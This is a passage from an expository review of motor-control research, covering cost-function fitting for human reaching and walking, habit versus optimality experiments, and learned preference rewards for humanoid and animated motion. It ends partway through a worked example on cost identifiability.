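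The mixture was worse than joint smoothness alone at predicting where people touched the bar. Joint smoothness missed the average endpoint by about 5 cm, the mixture by about 8 cm, energy alone by about 11 cm and the effort cost by 23 cm. Adding energy to smoothness therefore improved the predicted path but moved its end further from where people touched.

Berret and colleagues suggest that vision may have influenced the choice of endpoint, since people looked at the bar before closing their eyes. Alternatively, the weights may change with the starting posture. The model included neither possibility, and the bar left people free to choose their endpoint. The result supports energy more as part of the explanation for how the arm gets to the bar than for where on the bar it ends up.

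The division between energy and smoothness may also depend on assuming that the weights stay constant. *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* refits the data with weights that vary during the reach and finds that joint acceleration dominates and energy matters little.

### Weights and shares

It may seem odd that energy had ten times the weight of joint acceleration but a similar share of the total cost. But a cost's share, or contribution, depends on the size of the cost as well as on its weight:

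share of cost i = wᵢCᵢ / (w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + … + wₘCₘ)

where each C is the value of a cost for the best movement. If energy has a weight of 10 and acceleration a weight of 1, and their shares are 40% and 35%, then the acceleration cost must be nearly nine times as large as the energy cost. The weight of 10 mostly makes up for this difference in size.

Weights also depend on the units. Changing the joint angles from radians to degrees multiplies the squared acceleration by about 3,300, so its weight has to be about 3,300 times smaller to describe the same preference, while its share of the total cost stays the same. In the fit for the most typical participant, the geodesic cost had a considerable weight but contributed less than 1% of the total, so its weight alone would have made it look important.

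A cost's share of the total can also be misleading. If every possible movement had the same energy cost, energy could make up half of the total without affecting which movement was best. To find out whether a cost matters, researchers have to remove it and see whether the predictions get worse. Berret and colleagues did something like this with the two postures from which people's paths arched slightly, and found that no combination of costs without energy could reproduce the arch.

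A designer who copied the weights of a human cost into a robot might not reproduce each term's share of the total, although this is an inference from the formula and not a finding about robots. Suppose a robot arm has the same dimensions as a human arm but twice the mass. Any given movement would take twice the work, while the joint accelerations would stay the same. If energy and smoothness contributed 40 and 35 units to the cost in the human arm, they would contribute 80 and 35 in the robot. Energy's share of the two combined would rise from 53% to 70%, and the best movement would shift towards saving energy. To keep the human balance, the designer would have to halve the weight on energy.

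Berret and colleagues similarly suggest that the human brain might keep the shares constant and adjust the weights to suit each movement, and they note that this could be tested.

### Forces between the segments of the arm

A later experiment used the same method to study forces that muscles don't produce directly. When someone swings the upper arm, the forearm swings too, even if the elbow muscles do nothing. The torque that one moving part of the arm exerts on another is called an interaction torque. A person can use their muscles to cancel it, which makes the joints easier to control, or use it to help move the arm.

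Vu, Isableu and Berret (2016), in *Adaptive use of interaction torque during arm reaching movement*, asked ten people to bring a fingertip down onto a horizontal surface, wherever they liked. People moved at three speeds, with and without a weight of 0.4 to 0.8 kg on the forearm, and made 900 reaches in all. They touched the surface closer to the body when they moved faster or carried the weight. Faster movements and heavier arms produce larger interaction torques, but if people had simply cancelled these torques, their hands should have followed the same paths in every condition.

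The interaction torques also helped the movement. Vu and colleagues used an index that is positive when they assist the movement overall and negative when they oppose it. The index averaged 0.51 for slow reaches without the weight and 0.95 for fast reaches with it.

They then fitted three costs, which left two free weights. The kinematic cost was the jerk of the joint angles, which does not depend on forces. The energy cost was absolute work, and the third cost was torque change. On average, the kinematic cost made up 67% of the total, energy 16% and torque change 17%. When people moved faster or carried the load, the kinematic share fell and the other two rose, even though the weights on the costs were constant.

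The mixture reproduced the hand's path little better than the kinematic cost alone. The largest gap between the simulated and recorded paths averaged 5.5 cm for the mixture and 6.2 cm for the kinematic cost, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap was much larger for energy alone (15.5 cm) and torque change alone (11.4 cm). Vu and colleagues also compared the models with the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, such as the mixture's two additional weights, and for which lower scores are better. For the endpoint, the mixture scored 26.6, barely better than the kinematic cost's 27.0.

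The mixture predicted the torques much better than the kinematic cost did. Its average error on the interaction torque index was 0.18, compared with 1.49 for the kinematic cost, which often predicted that the torques would oppose the movement when they helped it. The mixture also had the better Akaike score, −15.2 compared with 6.7. Someone who looked only at the hand, and not at the torques, would have concluded that people minimise jerk rather than a combination of costs.

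This is better evidence for a mixture than a close fit to the path would be, because the fitting procedure compared only joint angles and so could not have chosen the weights to match the torques. However, Vu and colleagues calculated the torques from the recorded motion and a model of the arm's mass rather than measuring them directly, so any errors in that model would affect the comparison.

### How secure the weights are

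Berret and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in the method of their bar-reaching study. The search might stop at a local minimum, where every small change in the weights makes the fit worse although a quite different set would fit better. Even if it finds the best fit, other weights might fit equally well. Mathematicians had worked out when the answer is unique for some simpler problems, but Berret's team considered its own problem too complex for such a proof.

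They relied on three checks instead. First, they restarted the search from random weights and from roughly equal ones, and got much the same answer each time. Second, their conclusions held when they switched to the other distance measure. Third, the direct simulations showed that the combination of costs did better than the individual costs when everyone had the same weights.

Restarting the search from different points is a sensible precaution against local minima. If the restarts agree, that is also some evidence that the answer is unique, because different starting points should often lead to different answers if many sets of weights fit equally well. But agreement can't prove that the search found the best fit or that the answer is unique. Bečanović and colleagues ran simulations with known weights and sometimes recovered nearly the right movement from the wrong weights. They attribute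 this to costs that rise and fall together, such as joint velocity and joint jerk.

The direct simulations are a weaker check than they appear, because the 10:1 ratio came from the same 20 people whose reaches it was used to predict. Berret and colleagues also found that the mixture accurately predicted reaches to a fixed point, though such reaches are easier for many costs to predict.

None of these checks would reveal a cost missing from the list. The eight candidates left out theories based on noise and feedback, for example, because those theories did not fit the mathematical framework. Vu and colleagues acknowledge that a cost combining jerk with inaccuracy might look much like their mixture of jerk, energy and torque change. People might avoid large torques because these make the hand less accurate, as minimum variance suggests.

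The geodesic cost is a simpler alternative with no weights to fit. It predicted the bar reaches reasonably well, though not as well as the mixture. Berret and colleagues ask whether the improvement is worth the added complexity, and reply that the idea of combined costs holds either way, because geodesic paths are both smooth and low in effort. But if one formula produces movements with both qualities, people need not weigh energy against smoothness at all, and there would be no weights for inverse optimal control to recover.

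The view may also explain too much. If the brain can combine any costs in any proportions to suit the task, some combination will fit almost any movement. Berret and colleagues accept that such a theory "could be unfalsifiable" and suggest restricting it by letting costs that come from the task, such as accuracy, change freely while those that come from the body stay more fixed. Energy and smoothness are good candidates for the body's costs, since saving energy delays fatigue and smooth movement protects the muscles and joints.

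But they also expect people to give energy less weight when jumping as high as possible, so the weight of one supposedly stable cost depends on the task. To be testable, the theory would have to specify in advance how much each weight can change. Robot builders who borrow human weights need the same information. For example, Clever and Mombaur's *An Inverse Optimal Control Approach for the Transfer of Human Walking Motions* uses inverse optimal control to transfer human walking to humanoids.

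## The view that people settle for habit and good enough

Some researchers doubt that natural movement minimises any cost function. They think people learn ways of moving that work, repeat them out of habit, and improve them only when something prompts a change. If so, a cost function fitted to human movement summarises how people move but does not cause them to move that way.

Loeb (2012), in *Optimal isn't good enough*, accepts that optimality seems to suit the competitive drive of evolution, and that it attracts control engineers because it solves the problem of redundancy. However, the nervous system would need a way to find the optimum. According to *How might humans learn to use muscles?*, it can't calculate the optimum because the equations that turn commands into movement can't be run backwards, and it can't search for it because there are far too many possibilities to try.

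Brette, in *What is computational neuroscience?*, describes two objections to the idea that organisms behave optimally. The empirical objection is that they don't always do so, and the theoretical objection is that they only need to be good enough. Researchers can test the empirical objection by changing a person's body or surroundings so that the usual movement is no longer the best one.

### Working a useless muscle

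*Muscle Coordination Is Habitual Rather than Optimal* (de Rugy, Loeb and Carroll, 2012) studied the muscles of the wrist. Fifteen people pushed against a force sensor to move a cursor to one of 16 targets arranged in a circle. Electrodes recorded the activity of five muscles, and a computer model turned this activity into a simulated force that could move the cursor in place of the measured force. This let the researchers change a muscle's effect on the cursor without touching the arm.

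For six people, the experimenters removed one muscle from the model, so that tensing it no longer moved the cursor. The muscle's activity rose to 2.87 times its earlier level and did not fall over 768 trials, about an hour and a half. Someone who minimised effort would have gradually stopped using it.

A fixed habit would explain this. Suppose a person normally pushes the cursor upwards with three muscles, each working at one unit. The middle muscle adds a force of 1, and its two neighbours, which pull at an angle, add 0.8 each, for a total of 2.6. If the middle muscle no longer affects the cursor, its neighbours must each work at about 1.6 units to replace the lost force. Resting the middle muscle then requires the least activity, about 3.3 units in all. A person who can only scale up the whole pattern will raise all three muscles to about 1.6 units, for a total of about 4.9. People did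 roughly this, and scaled-up versions of their old patterns accounted for 85% of the variation in muscle activity.

In another test, the researchers made one muscle's effect on the cursor unusually noisy. Minimum variance predicts that people will use that muscle less, but its activity did not change.

People could still feel the real force at the wrist, which no longer matched the cursor, and this might have confused them. De Rugy and colleagues therefore weakened a real muscle by electrically stimulating it while they stretched it. Their optimal control model predicted that the muscle's activity would rise by 17% on average, but it rose by 80%.

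The experiments lasted two hours at most, so people might have found the optimum with more practice. De Rugy and colleagues reply that people quickly learned to hit the targets again, and ask why they did not also learn to do so with less effort. One reason may be that wasted effort in one small muscle is harder to notice than a missed target. *Neuromuscular control*, a review, reports that people reduce their muscle activity and energy use as they learn new tasks. It adds that nobody has fully established that the nervous system chooses muscles to save effort, and that models based on effort tend to underestimate how much people tense opposing muscles.

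### Repeating the last solution

Habit can also keep people at a local minimum, just as a search for weights can stop at one. In *Motor Memory and Local Minimization of Error and Effort, Not Global Optimization*, Ganesh, Haruno and colleagues (2010) designed a task with two separate solutions. A machine shook each person's wrist, and the person had to keep the shaking within 3 degrees. They didn't know that the machine adjusted the shaking according to how hard they tensed their wrist muscles. They could succeed with a fairly relaxed wrist or a very stiff one, but not with a level of tension in between.

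About half the people started with the relaxed solution and the rest with the stiff one. On some later trials, the experimenters made people hold 30% or 70% of their maximum tension for the first five seconds. If people minimised effort, those who had tried the relaxed solution would have kept using it. In the first version of the task, all five people repeated whichever solution the experimenters had last imposed, even when it was the stiff one, which took far more effort. A second version, with ten new people, gave a similar result.

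People did save effort within each solution. All 15 gradually relaxed their muscles, and in the second version they did so even when it let the wrist shake a little more. But they didn't seem to know that they were repeating themselves. When asked about their strategy, eight of the ten people in the second version said they had none beyond keeping the wrist inside the target.

Ganesh and colleagues compare this with the high jump. Athletes had refined the straddle technique for years before Dick Fosbury introduced a different style that took less effort. They call the example crude and acknowledge that their own task involved holding a posture, so the results may not apply to movements like reaching.

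### Cheaper reaches and cheaper steps

Kistemaker, Wong and Gribble (2010) tested reaching in *The central nervous system does not minimize energy cost in arm movements*. People held the handle of a robot that pushed against the hand, with forces chosen so that the path using the least energy differed substantially from their usual one. Even after long exposure to these forces, people moved exactly as they did without them. The researchers then had them practise the lowest-energy path, but people still did not use it when they could choose freely again.

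The best evidence against this view comes from experiments on walking. In *Humans Can Continuously Optimize Energetic Cost during Walking*, Selinger, O'Connor and colleagues (2015) fitted people with an exoskeleton, a pair of motorised leg braces that resisted knee movement. In one condition, resistance increased with step frequency, so stepping more slowly than usual took the least energy. In the other, resistance decreased with step frequency, so stepping faster than usual took the least energy. The treadmill ran at a constant 1.25 m/s, and people normally took about 108 steps a minute.

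For the first 12 minutes with the resistance on, people kept to their usual step frequency. The researchers then had them walk with faster and slower steps for 15 minutes, partly in time to a metronome. When people could choose their frequency again, they shifted towards the new optimum. They took 5.7% fewer steps a minute when fast steps took more energy, and 6.9% more when slow steps did. These changes reduced their energy use by 8.1% and 4.0%, respectively.

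The frequencies with the least resistance lay further from normal. When a metronome had held people at those frequencies, they returned within seconds to one that had more resistance but took less energy, so they weren't just avoiding the resistance. Abram, Selinger and Donelan (2019) found a similar result for step width.

These results are hard to explain by habit alone, but habit helps explain why people didn't change their step frequency for the first 12 minutes. It also fits with people keeping their new step frequency for minutes after the researchers turned the resistance off, even though the old one again took the least energy.

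Selinger, Wong and colleagues (2019), in *How humans initiate energy optimization and converge on their optimal gaits*, later tested 36 walkers to learn what makes people start to adapt. Some people whose steps naturally varied a lot adapted without prompting. Most kept their old gait until the researchers had them experience gaits that used less energy, and then converged on the new optimum over tens of seconds. A stronger incentive apparently can't replace this experience. Simha, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing the gradient of energetic cost does not initiate adaptation in human walking*, found that people did not start adapting even when energy use changed more steeply with their gait.

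Selinger and colleagues suggest that people may need less prompting outside the laboratory, where changes in speed and terrain make their steps vary anyway. Laboratory tasks can also make people look less optimal than they are. On treadmills, people seem to switch between walking and running earlier than they would if they were minimising energy use. *Realistic overground gait transitions are not sharp but involve gradually changing walk-run mixtures* (2025) reports that people travelling over ordinary ground mix the two gaits at intermediate speeds, as expected if they are minimising energy use, and suggests that this everyday behaviour explains the apparent mistake on treadmills.

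Lack of experience can't fully explain the reaching result, because the participants had practised the path that used the least energy. One possible reason reaching differs from walking is that a reach is over in under a second, while an inefficient gait wastes energy with every step. Nobody has compared the two directly.

Another reply is that smooth movement itself saves energy, so the nervous system may not need a separate reason to avoid jerk. Wong, Cluff and colleagues (2021) argue this in *The energetic basis for smooth human arm movements*. In their experiment with ten people, jerkier reaching used more metabolic energy. They propose that muscles use energy to move calcium when producing force, and use more when they produce the force faster. Jerky movement would therefore take more energy because it needs rapid changes in force. Jeremy Wong also worked on the force-field and exoskeleton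 experiments, so the same researcher has contributed to both sides of this argument.

The energy muscles use to pump calcium would explain why smooth reaching is a good habit in ordinary life, but it would not show that people give up the habit when another path takes less energy.

### When an optimality claim can fail

Any movement is optimal for some cost function. Suppose a researcher records the path of a person's hand and defines the cost of every path as its squared distance from the recorded one. The recorded path then has zero cost and every other path has a higher cost. The fit is perfect only because the researcher copied the data into the cost function, which gives no information about how the person will move tomorrow.

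Extra terms can have the same effect less obviously. In the wrist-shaking task, suppose the relaxed solution takes 30 units of effort and the stiff one takes 70. A person who sticks with the stiff solution is not minimising effort. But adding a penalty of 50 for switching makes staying stiff optimal, because its total is 70 and the total for changing is 80.

A penalty for switching can be tested if its value is fixed. At a value of 50, the person should switch once the difference in effort exceeds 50, and an experiment could show that to be wrong. The penalty becomes an excuse for failed predictions only if researchers choose a new value for every result.

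De Rugy and colleagues therefore argue that researchers can't use the same data to infer a cost function and to test whether people move optimally. In a proper test, researchers fix the cost function in one condition, change the body, the forces or the feedback, and predict the new movement. If people don't move as predicted, either the cost function is wrong or people did not minimise it.

Reviewers made a similar criticism of *Optimization of energy and time predicts dynamic speeds for human walking*, which reports that minimising energy plus time can explain how people vary their speed during a walk. They objected to the claim that people actually optimise the two, and wrote that supporting it directly would require changing the energy cost and the time cost independently.

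In *The cost of moving optimally*, Kistemaker, Wong and Gribble (2014) tested eight cost functions. They used a detailed model of the arm to compute the best 30 cm reach under each one. Without outside forces, the best paths were all similar, curving slightly to the left. The researchers then applied forces to people's arms that made it easier to curve to the right. For some people, they also bent the displayed path of the hand by up to 30 mm, so that a straight reach looked curved. This visual change altered neither the forces on the arm nor the movement needed to hit the target.

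The table shows how much the path's largest sideways deviation changed for five of the costs and for the people who experienced each change on its own.

| | Strong forces only | Display bent 30 mm to the right only |
|---|---|---|
| Muscle activation, squared | 47 mm right | No change |
| Muscle force, squared | 124 mm right | No change |
| Change in muscle torque | 22 mm right | No change |
| Jerk of the joints | No change | No change |
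| Felt and seen jerk combined | No change | 8 mm left |
| What people did | 1.5 mm left (not significant) | 7 mm left |

All six costs that depend on muscles failed, including three that are not in the table. The combined cost, which adds the jerk people feel in their joints to the jerk they see on the screen, did well. The researchers chose its weight to fit the results, but a weight they derived from ordinary reaches was nearly the same and gave similar predictions.

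The eight costs did not include the calcium cost. The most similar was the change in muscle torque, which also penalises rapid changes in force, and it wrongly predicted a 22 mm shift. The idea that people choose the path of a reach to save energy would therefore probably still fail with a calcium cost added, although a direct test might show otherwise.

The experiment supports habit less than it might seem to. A habit of moving the hand along its usual path would explain why people ignored the forces, but not why they compensated for the bent display when they didn't need to. A habit of making reaches look and feel nearly straight would explain both results, and so would minimum jerk. Kistemaker and colleagues accept that people may not be optimising anything, since any process that plans the movement's shape this way would fit their data.

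### One best motion or many acceptable ones

De Rugy and colleagues list remotely controlled robots among the fields their findings affect, but neither side works out what its view means for a robot's reward. What follows is therefore an inference from their results.

If people minimise a cost, a robot meant to move like them should lose reward for any departure from the minimum. If people settle for good enough, the reward should be flat across a range of acceptable motions. For example, a designer could penalise only the part of the cost above 10. Motions with costs of 4 and 9 would then score equally well, and a motion with a cost of 13 would lose 3 points. The robot could choose among the acceptable motions on other grounds, such as speed or battery life.

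For small variations, the two rewards may differ little in practice. When fast steps took more energy in the exoskeleton experiment, people changed their step frequency by 5.7% to reach the new optimum, which cut their energy use by 8.1%. Their step frequency naturally varied by about 1.1%. If the energy curve is roughly quadratic near its lowest point, a frequency that far from the best one would use only about 0.3% more energy. *Optimization and variability can coexist* (Bauer, Bialek and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that a system can vary widely while performing close to its best, because some combinations of its settings hardly affect performance. Varied movement is therefore weak evidence against optimality.

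The choice matters more when good solutions lie far apart. A reward with a single peak at the relaxed wrist would score the stiff wrist as a failure, even though it also works. A robot that copied people's average tension could do even worse, because the average of 30% and 70% is 50%, which may not work at all. And if people repeat whatever they did last, a reward based only on the current movement can't fully predict what they will do.

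Preference comparisons could help to distinguish a reward that peaks at the lowest-cost motion from one that is flat across a range of motions. If observers find a range of motions equally acceptable, they should choose each of any two motions in it about equally often, even when one has a noticeably lower cost. If they want the minimum, they should choose the lower-cost motion more often as the difference in cost grows. But these comparisons would show what observers want from a robot, and people could prefer the minimum in a robot without ever reaching it in their own movements.

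## The view that robots should learn from observers' judgements

If a robot moves naturally whenever people think it does, its builder can ask people to judge its motion and train it on their answers. The builder would not need to know whether people move by minimising one cost, combining several or repeating whatever has worked before.

The main argument for this view is that people easily recognise natural motion, but nobody has managed to write down what makes it natural. Liu and colleagues consider comparisons useful in general when quality is easier to recognise than to express as a fixed objective. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, note that rules such as symmetry, stability and low effort can make simulated characters more realistic. But these rules don't suit every behaviour, and designers may have to rebalance them for each task. A rule also misses faults its designer didn't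 anticipate. *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* (2024) gives the example of rules about foot contact with the ground, which don't penalise an arm that twists in an impossible way.

The approach goes back to *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, in which Christiano and colleagues used people's choices between short clips to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

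### From choices to a score

*Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* introduces MotionCritic, a reward model for human motion. The researchers used motion generators, neural networks that animate a human body performing an action such as "walk" or "drink". For each question, a generator made four 2.5-second clips of the same action. Ten adults hired through an annotation company watched the four clips side by side and, for most questions, picked the most natural one. They could also answer "all good" or "all bad", but did so for only 2.3% of the 18,260 questions.

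The judges had guidelines with examples of unacceptable motion, such as stuttering, hands passing through a leg, or a body that drifts instead of walking. An expert checked a tenth of each batch, and the judges had to redo the batch if too many of their answers differed from the expert's. When all ten judges answered the same 312 questions, they were unanimous on 82%. This agreement is high, probably in part because of the guidelines, so people without them might agree less.

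Each answer gave three comparisons, pairing the chosen clip with each of the others, for a total of 52,563. MotionCritic gives each clip a single score, and the researchers trained it on these comparisons with the standard Bradley-Terry loss.

MotionCritic scored the clip that judges chose above the alternative in 85.1% of comparisons held back from training. Guessing would achieve 50%, and always choosing the clip with less jerk achieved 65.5%. The best hand-written rule, based on ground contact, achieved 71.8%. MotionCritic's accuracy fell to 80.1% when the test used only judges who had not contributed to the training data, which is a fairer estimate of how well it would predict a stranger's choices. Its accuracy was 81.4% on clips from a different generator.

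The researchers also tried combining MotionCritic with jerk, acceleration and two rules about foot contact. Accuracy barely changed (85.2%, against 85.0% for MotionCritic alone), so the network had apparently already learned most of what these measures could add. However, all the clips showed human bodies, so the same score might not suit a robot. Projects such as HumanScore and the Motion Turing Test study the motion of humanoids instead.

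### Improving a generator with the score

The researchers next used MotionCritic to improve one of the generators, which starts with random noise and removes it in 1,000 small steps until only a motion is left. In each round of fine-tuning, they first trained the generator on recorded human motion, as in the original training. Then they ran it through some of the steps, had it produce a finished motion in a single step from there, and adjusted it to raise MotionCritic's score for that motion. They did this for 800 rounds, compared with 350,000 in the original training.

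| Rounds of fine-tuning | Average MotionCritic score | Distance from recorded motion | Motions that match the requested action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.64 | 0.13 | 98% |
| 400 | 2.54 | 0.11 | 98% |
| 600 | 2.78 | 0.18 | 98% |
| 700 | 3.45 | 0.54 | 92% |
| 800 | 2.73 | 0.50 | 88% |

The third column gives the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated and recorded motions. Five new judges compared motions from different stages of fine-tuning, and their ratings kept rising as fine-tuning went on. The researchers also saw much less jitter, twisting and floating.

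But after 600 rounds, the generator increasingly produced the wrong action. The judges had little chance to penalise this, because the researchers hid the name of the action in the original questions and the later comparisons. MotionCritic therefore measures whether a motion looks right for a human body, but not whether it looks right for the task, so a convincing jump could score well even when the requested action was drinking.

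### A reward from recordings alone

An adversarial motion prior needs no judgements at all, only recordings of the kind of motion the designer wants. A motion prior is a term in a robot's objective that favours a certain style whatever the task. Peng and colleagues learn theirs with a second neural network, the discriminator, whose input is two successive snapshots of a body. The snapshots include the joint angles, their speeds and the positions of the hands and feet. Training pushes the discriminator's output, D, towards 1 for snapshots from the recordings and towards −1 for snapshots from the simulated character. The character's reward for style is then:

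r_style = max[0, 1 − ¼(D − 1)²]

The reward is 1 if the output is 1, which is the target output for a recording. It falls to 0.75 if the output is 0, and to 0 if the output is −1. In the experiments, this reward made up half of the total, and the other half came from a task such as walking to a target or dribbling a ball.

The character and the discriminator take turns training. As the character's motion gets closer to the recordings, the discriminator trains on the new attempts, so any remaining differences begin to lower the character's reward. Nobody has to specify which recording to copy or when, and the same prior can serve several tasks.

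The method has a reputation for instability. If the discriminator's output changes steeply around real recordings, the character can overshoot natural motion instead of settling there. Peng and colleagues therefore penalise steep changes. They also train the discriminator on both old and new attempts by the character, so that it doesn't fit only the most recent batch.

Like inverse optimal control, an adversarial prior relies on data from movers, but it doesn't assume that they minimised anything. It rewards whatever resembles the recordings, including their faults. In one of the MotionCritic studies, people compared 120 pairs, each containing a generated motion and a recording from HumanAct12, a dataset of human actions. They preferred the generated motion in 62.5% of the pairs and the recording in 15.8%, because the dataset contains poor recordings. A prior trained on these recordings would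 presumably reward the errors that people disliked.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a character may be unable to reproduce a recorded person's motion exactly if their bodies differ, although they found that the discriminator still gave a useful reward. The same would apply to a humanoid robot with unusually heavy legs.

### Letting users set the style

Neither MotionCritic nor an adversarial prior lets someone ask the same robot to move differently. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Many Styles*, use a method called PrefAMP to train humanoids whose style users can adjust. A user sets weights on five hand-written terms:

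- **Energy:** less power used
- **Arm swing:** faster rotation of the shoulders
- **Foot clearance:** feet lifted higher during a step
- **Step width:** feet further apart
- **Smoothness:** smaller changes from one command to the next

The five weights add up to one. In one of the simulators, the total reward is:

r = 0.3 r_task + w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₅r₅

In the other, the total also includes an adversarial motion prior, with the same weight as the task. The controller receives randomly chosen weights as an input during training, so a user can later set the weights to change the style without retraining the robot.

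This is again a weighted sum of basis costs, with the signs reversed. Energy and smoothness resemble the two main costs that Berret and colleagues found in reaching, but they inferred the weights from people's movements, whereas PrefAMP takes them from the user. PrefAMP also brings back the problem of writing down what people want. For example, the step-width term rewards only wider steps, so someone who wants narrow ones can only give that term a low weight.

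Huang and colleagues studied when to combine the reward terms during training. The simplest method adds up the rewards at each moment, and all later calculations use the total. Another method first estimates, for each term, how much better an action turned out than expected, then adds up these estimates, which are called advantages. Two other methods combine the terms only just before the controller is adjusted.

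The table compares the first two methods. The response is how much a term's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises per unit of its own weight. The side effect is the average change in each of the other four terms.

| Simulator | What is added up | Response | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoMotions | Rewards | 0.454 | 0.285 |
| ProtoMotions | Advantages | 0.232 | 0.108 |
| MimicKit | Rewards | 0.510 | 0.402 |
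| MimicKit | Advantages | 0.485 | 0.350 |

In ProtoMotions, adding up the rewards made the style easier to change than adding up the advantages did, and gave a better score on the walking task (0.76 against 0.41), but it caused larger side effects. In MimicKit, the two methods differed less, and adding up the advantages gave the wider range of styles, the reverse of the ProtoMotions result. Combining the terms at a later stage reduced the side effects in both simulators, but no method was best on every measure.

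Some side effects are probably unavoidable, since lifting the feet higher takes energy. Smoothness was particularly hard to control in ProtoMotions. When the researchers added up the rewards, a higher weight on smoothness changed the other terms more (0.38 on average) than it changed smoothness (0.17). When they added up the advantages, it had almost no effect on smoothness (0.01). Turning up the smoothness might therefore change the robot's walk without making it much smoother.

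The "preferences" in these experiments were randomly drawn weights, and nobody judged the resulting motions. The results show how well a controller follows a set of weights, but people may not know which weights would produce the motion they want.

### Whose judgements the robot learns

A reward model trained on many people's judgements normally gives each motion one score, so it averages over their disagreements. Suppose 20 people rate two robot gestures from 1 to 5. Half of them give a big wave 5, and the other half find it excessive and give it 1, so it averages 3. A small nod gets 3 from sixteen people and 4 from the other four, so it averages 3.2. A robot trained on the averages will nod, although half the people would much rather see it wave.

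An experiment with Pepper, a humanoid robot built for social settings, shows how averaged feedback can narrow a robot's behaviour. In *Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Salim and colleagues (2026) had a language model write code for gestures to accompany 50 phrases, such as "Good job, keep it up!" In each of five rounds, 50 new people rated videos of the gestures for expressiveness, relevance and fluidity. The researchers averaged each gesture's ratings and trained the model to prefer gestures with higher averages. They also added a summary of the feedback, including written comments, to the model's instructions.

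Ratings improved significantly in every category. For example, the average relevance rating for encouraging gestures rose from 2.00 to 2.78 out of 5. But after some people objected to arm movements in the first round, Pepper largely stopped moving its arms, and by the third round it often just nodded. When the researchers removed the feedback summary from the final model's instructions, the model used the same four or five gestures for everything. People had rated each gesture separately, so no rating directly rewarded variety.

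People in this study generally preferred a few smooth movements to many large ones, so averaging is not the only possible explanation. The summary also accounted for most of the improvement, while training on the averaged ratings mainly helped with relevance and fluidity. The researchers acknowledge cultural biases in the judgements of the participants, who came from Australia, the UK and the US. People elsewhere might want a robot to use its arms more.

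Instead of using a single average, one can group people with similar tastes. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared one reward for everybody, separate rewards for two, three or five groups, and an individual reward for each person. Thirty simulated users labelled short stretches of simulated locomotion as good or bad. For a one-legged hopping robot, each user's taste was a weighted sum of energy efficiency, stable posture and regular gait. The researchers measured how satisfied users were with the resulting motion, on average and among the least satisfied 30%.

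When each user gave between 10 and 50 labels, the group rewards did much better overall than the individual rewards, which had too little data, and the shared reward, which had to fit contradictory labels. With 500 labels per user, individual rewards gave the highest average satisfaction. The shared reward served the worst-off users well when labels were scarce, but its performance fell sharply as the number of labels per user rose from 100 to 500.

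The researchers programmed these users to have fixed weights on three features. Real people's tastes may not divide so neatly into groups. Kim and colleagues also have a practical reason for using only a few rewards, since a manufacturer has to validate every controller it releases. In the United States, for instance, powered exoskeletons for medical use require software validation and clinical evaluation.

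How much disagreement is hidden by averaging observers' judgements probably depends on what they are judging. The MotionCritic judges nearly always agreed, but many of their choices involved obvious faults such as jitter or a floating body. People seem more likely to disagree about how widely a humanoid should step or how much it should gesture. If so, a shared reward would be good enough for removing faults, and individual or group rewards would matter more for style.

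### Motions that score well and look wrong

Critics of learned rewards worry that a robot trained hard enough will find motions that score well but look wrong. Suppose judges compare clips of people walking and usually choose the one with less jitter. A reward model could fit their choices by giving higher scores to bodies that move less. It would predict new choices between walking clips quite well, but a robot could get the highest score by standing still. Accuracy on held-out comparisons therefore doesn't guarantee that the reward is safe to maximise, because training can lead the robot to motions unlike any the judges compared.

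Motion researchers have seen this happen. When the MotionCritic researchers fine-tuned a generator without a limit on the score, it tended to inflate the scores of a few motions. The average score rose, but overall performance got worse. *EasyTune* (Tan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure with a reward for matching a written description. With continued training, the motions fitted the text but their dynamics became less realistic, and one figure kept lifting its foot. *EasyTune* learned its reward without human judgements, so the problem is not limited to rewards that use them.

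Hand-written rewards have the same weakness. *PhysMoDPO* (2026) reports that rewarding only accurate tracking favoured overly cautious motions. Adding a penalty for sliding feet clearly improved jerk and FID.

The MotionCritic researchers capped the score at 12, roughly the highest score for recorded human motion, so motions above the cap no longer affect training. This stops extreme inflation, but the generator was already producing more wrong actions at 700 rounds, when the average score was only 3.45. A second safeguard penalises the generator for changing too much between one round and the next. This slows the drift, but many small changes could still add up, so continued training on recorded motion is probably the better safeguard.

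Stopping training early is simpler. After 600 rounds, the generator had made most of its improvement in score and still produced the right action 98% of the time. But researchers can only tell when to stop by measuring something other than the score. *EasyTune* similarly stops training based on performance on separate validation data, and it also penalises departures from the original model.

Another remedy is to reward several qualities at once. Tan, Weng and colleagues (2026) warn in *MotionRFT* that optimising only one, such as human preference, may harm the others. Their reward model scores how well a motion matches its description, how much people would like it and whether it looks authentic. A natural-looking motion should then lose reward if it shows the wrong action, but someone still has to decide how to weight the scores.

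The discriminator in an adversarial prior keeps training on the character's latest motions. If the character finds a strange motion that earns a high reward, the discriminator can therefore learn to distinguish it from the recordings. MotionCritic, by contrast, stayed fixed while the generator changed. Collecting new judgements during training could also correct a preference-based reward, but it would require more work from the judges.

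The MotionCritic paper also advises against using the same model to train a generator and to measure its quality, since a higher score could then come from either better motion or exploiting flaws in the model. New judges would provide a more independent test, but they would need to know what the robot was supposed to be doing.

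## Can the cost or reward be recovered from the data?

Even if people do minimise a cost, an inverse method can return the wrong one. Two costs may predict exactly the same movements, so they can't be distinguished with any amount of data. They may also predict movements that differ too little to measure. Even when the predictions differ clearly, recording noise or an incomplete list of candidate costs can make the method return the wrong cost. Rewards learned from people's judgements have similar weaknesses.

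### Different costs, identical movements

A body moves along a line, with position x relative to a resting place and velocity u. One possible cost builds up at a rate of 4x² + u², which penalises both distance from the resting place and speed. Another builds up at a rate of 8x² + 2u² + 6xu. This looks like a different kind of cost because its last term penalises moving away from the resting place and rewards moving back.

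However, u is the rate of change of x, which makes 6xu the rate of change of 3x². Over a movement of duration T, this term adds up to the final value of 3x² minus its starting value, whatever the body does in between:

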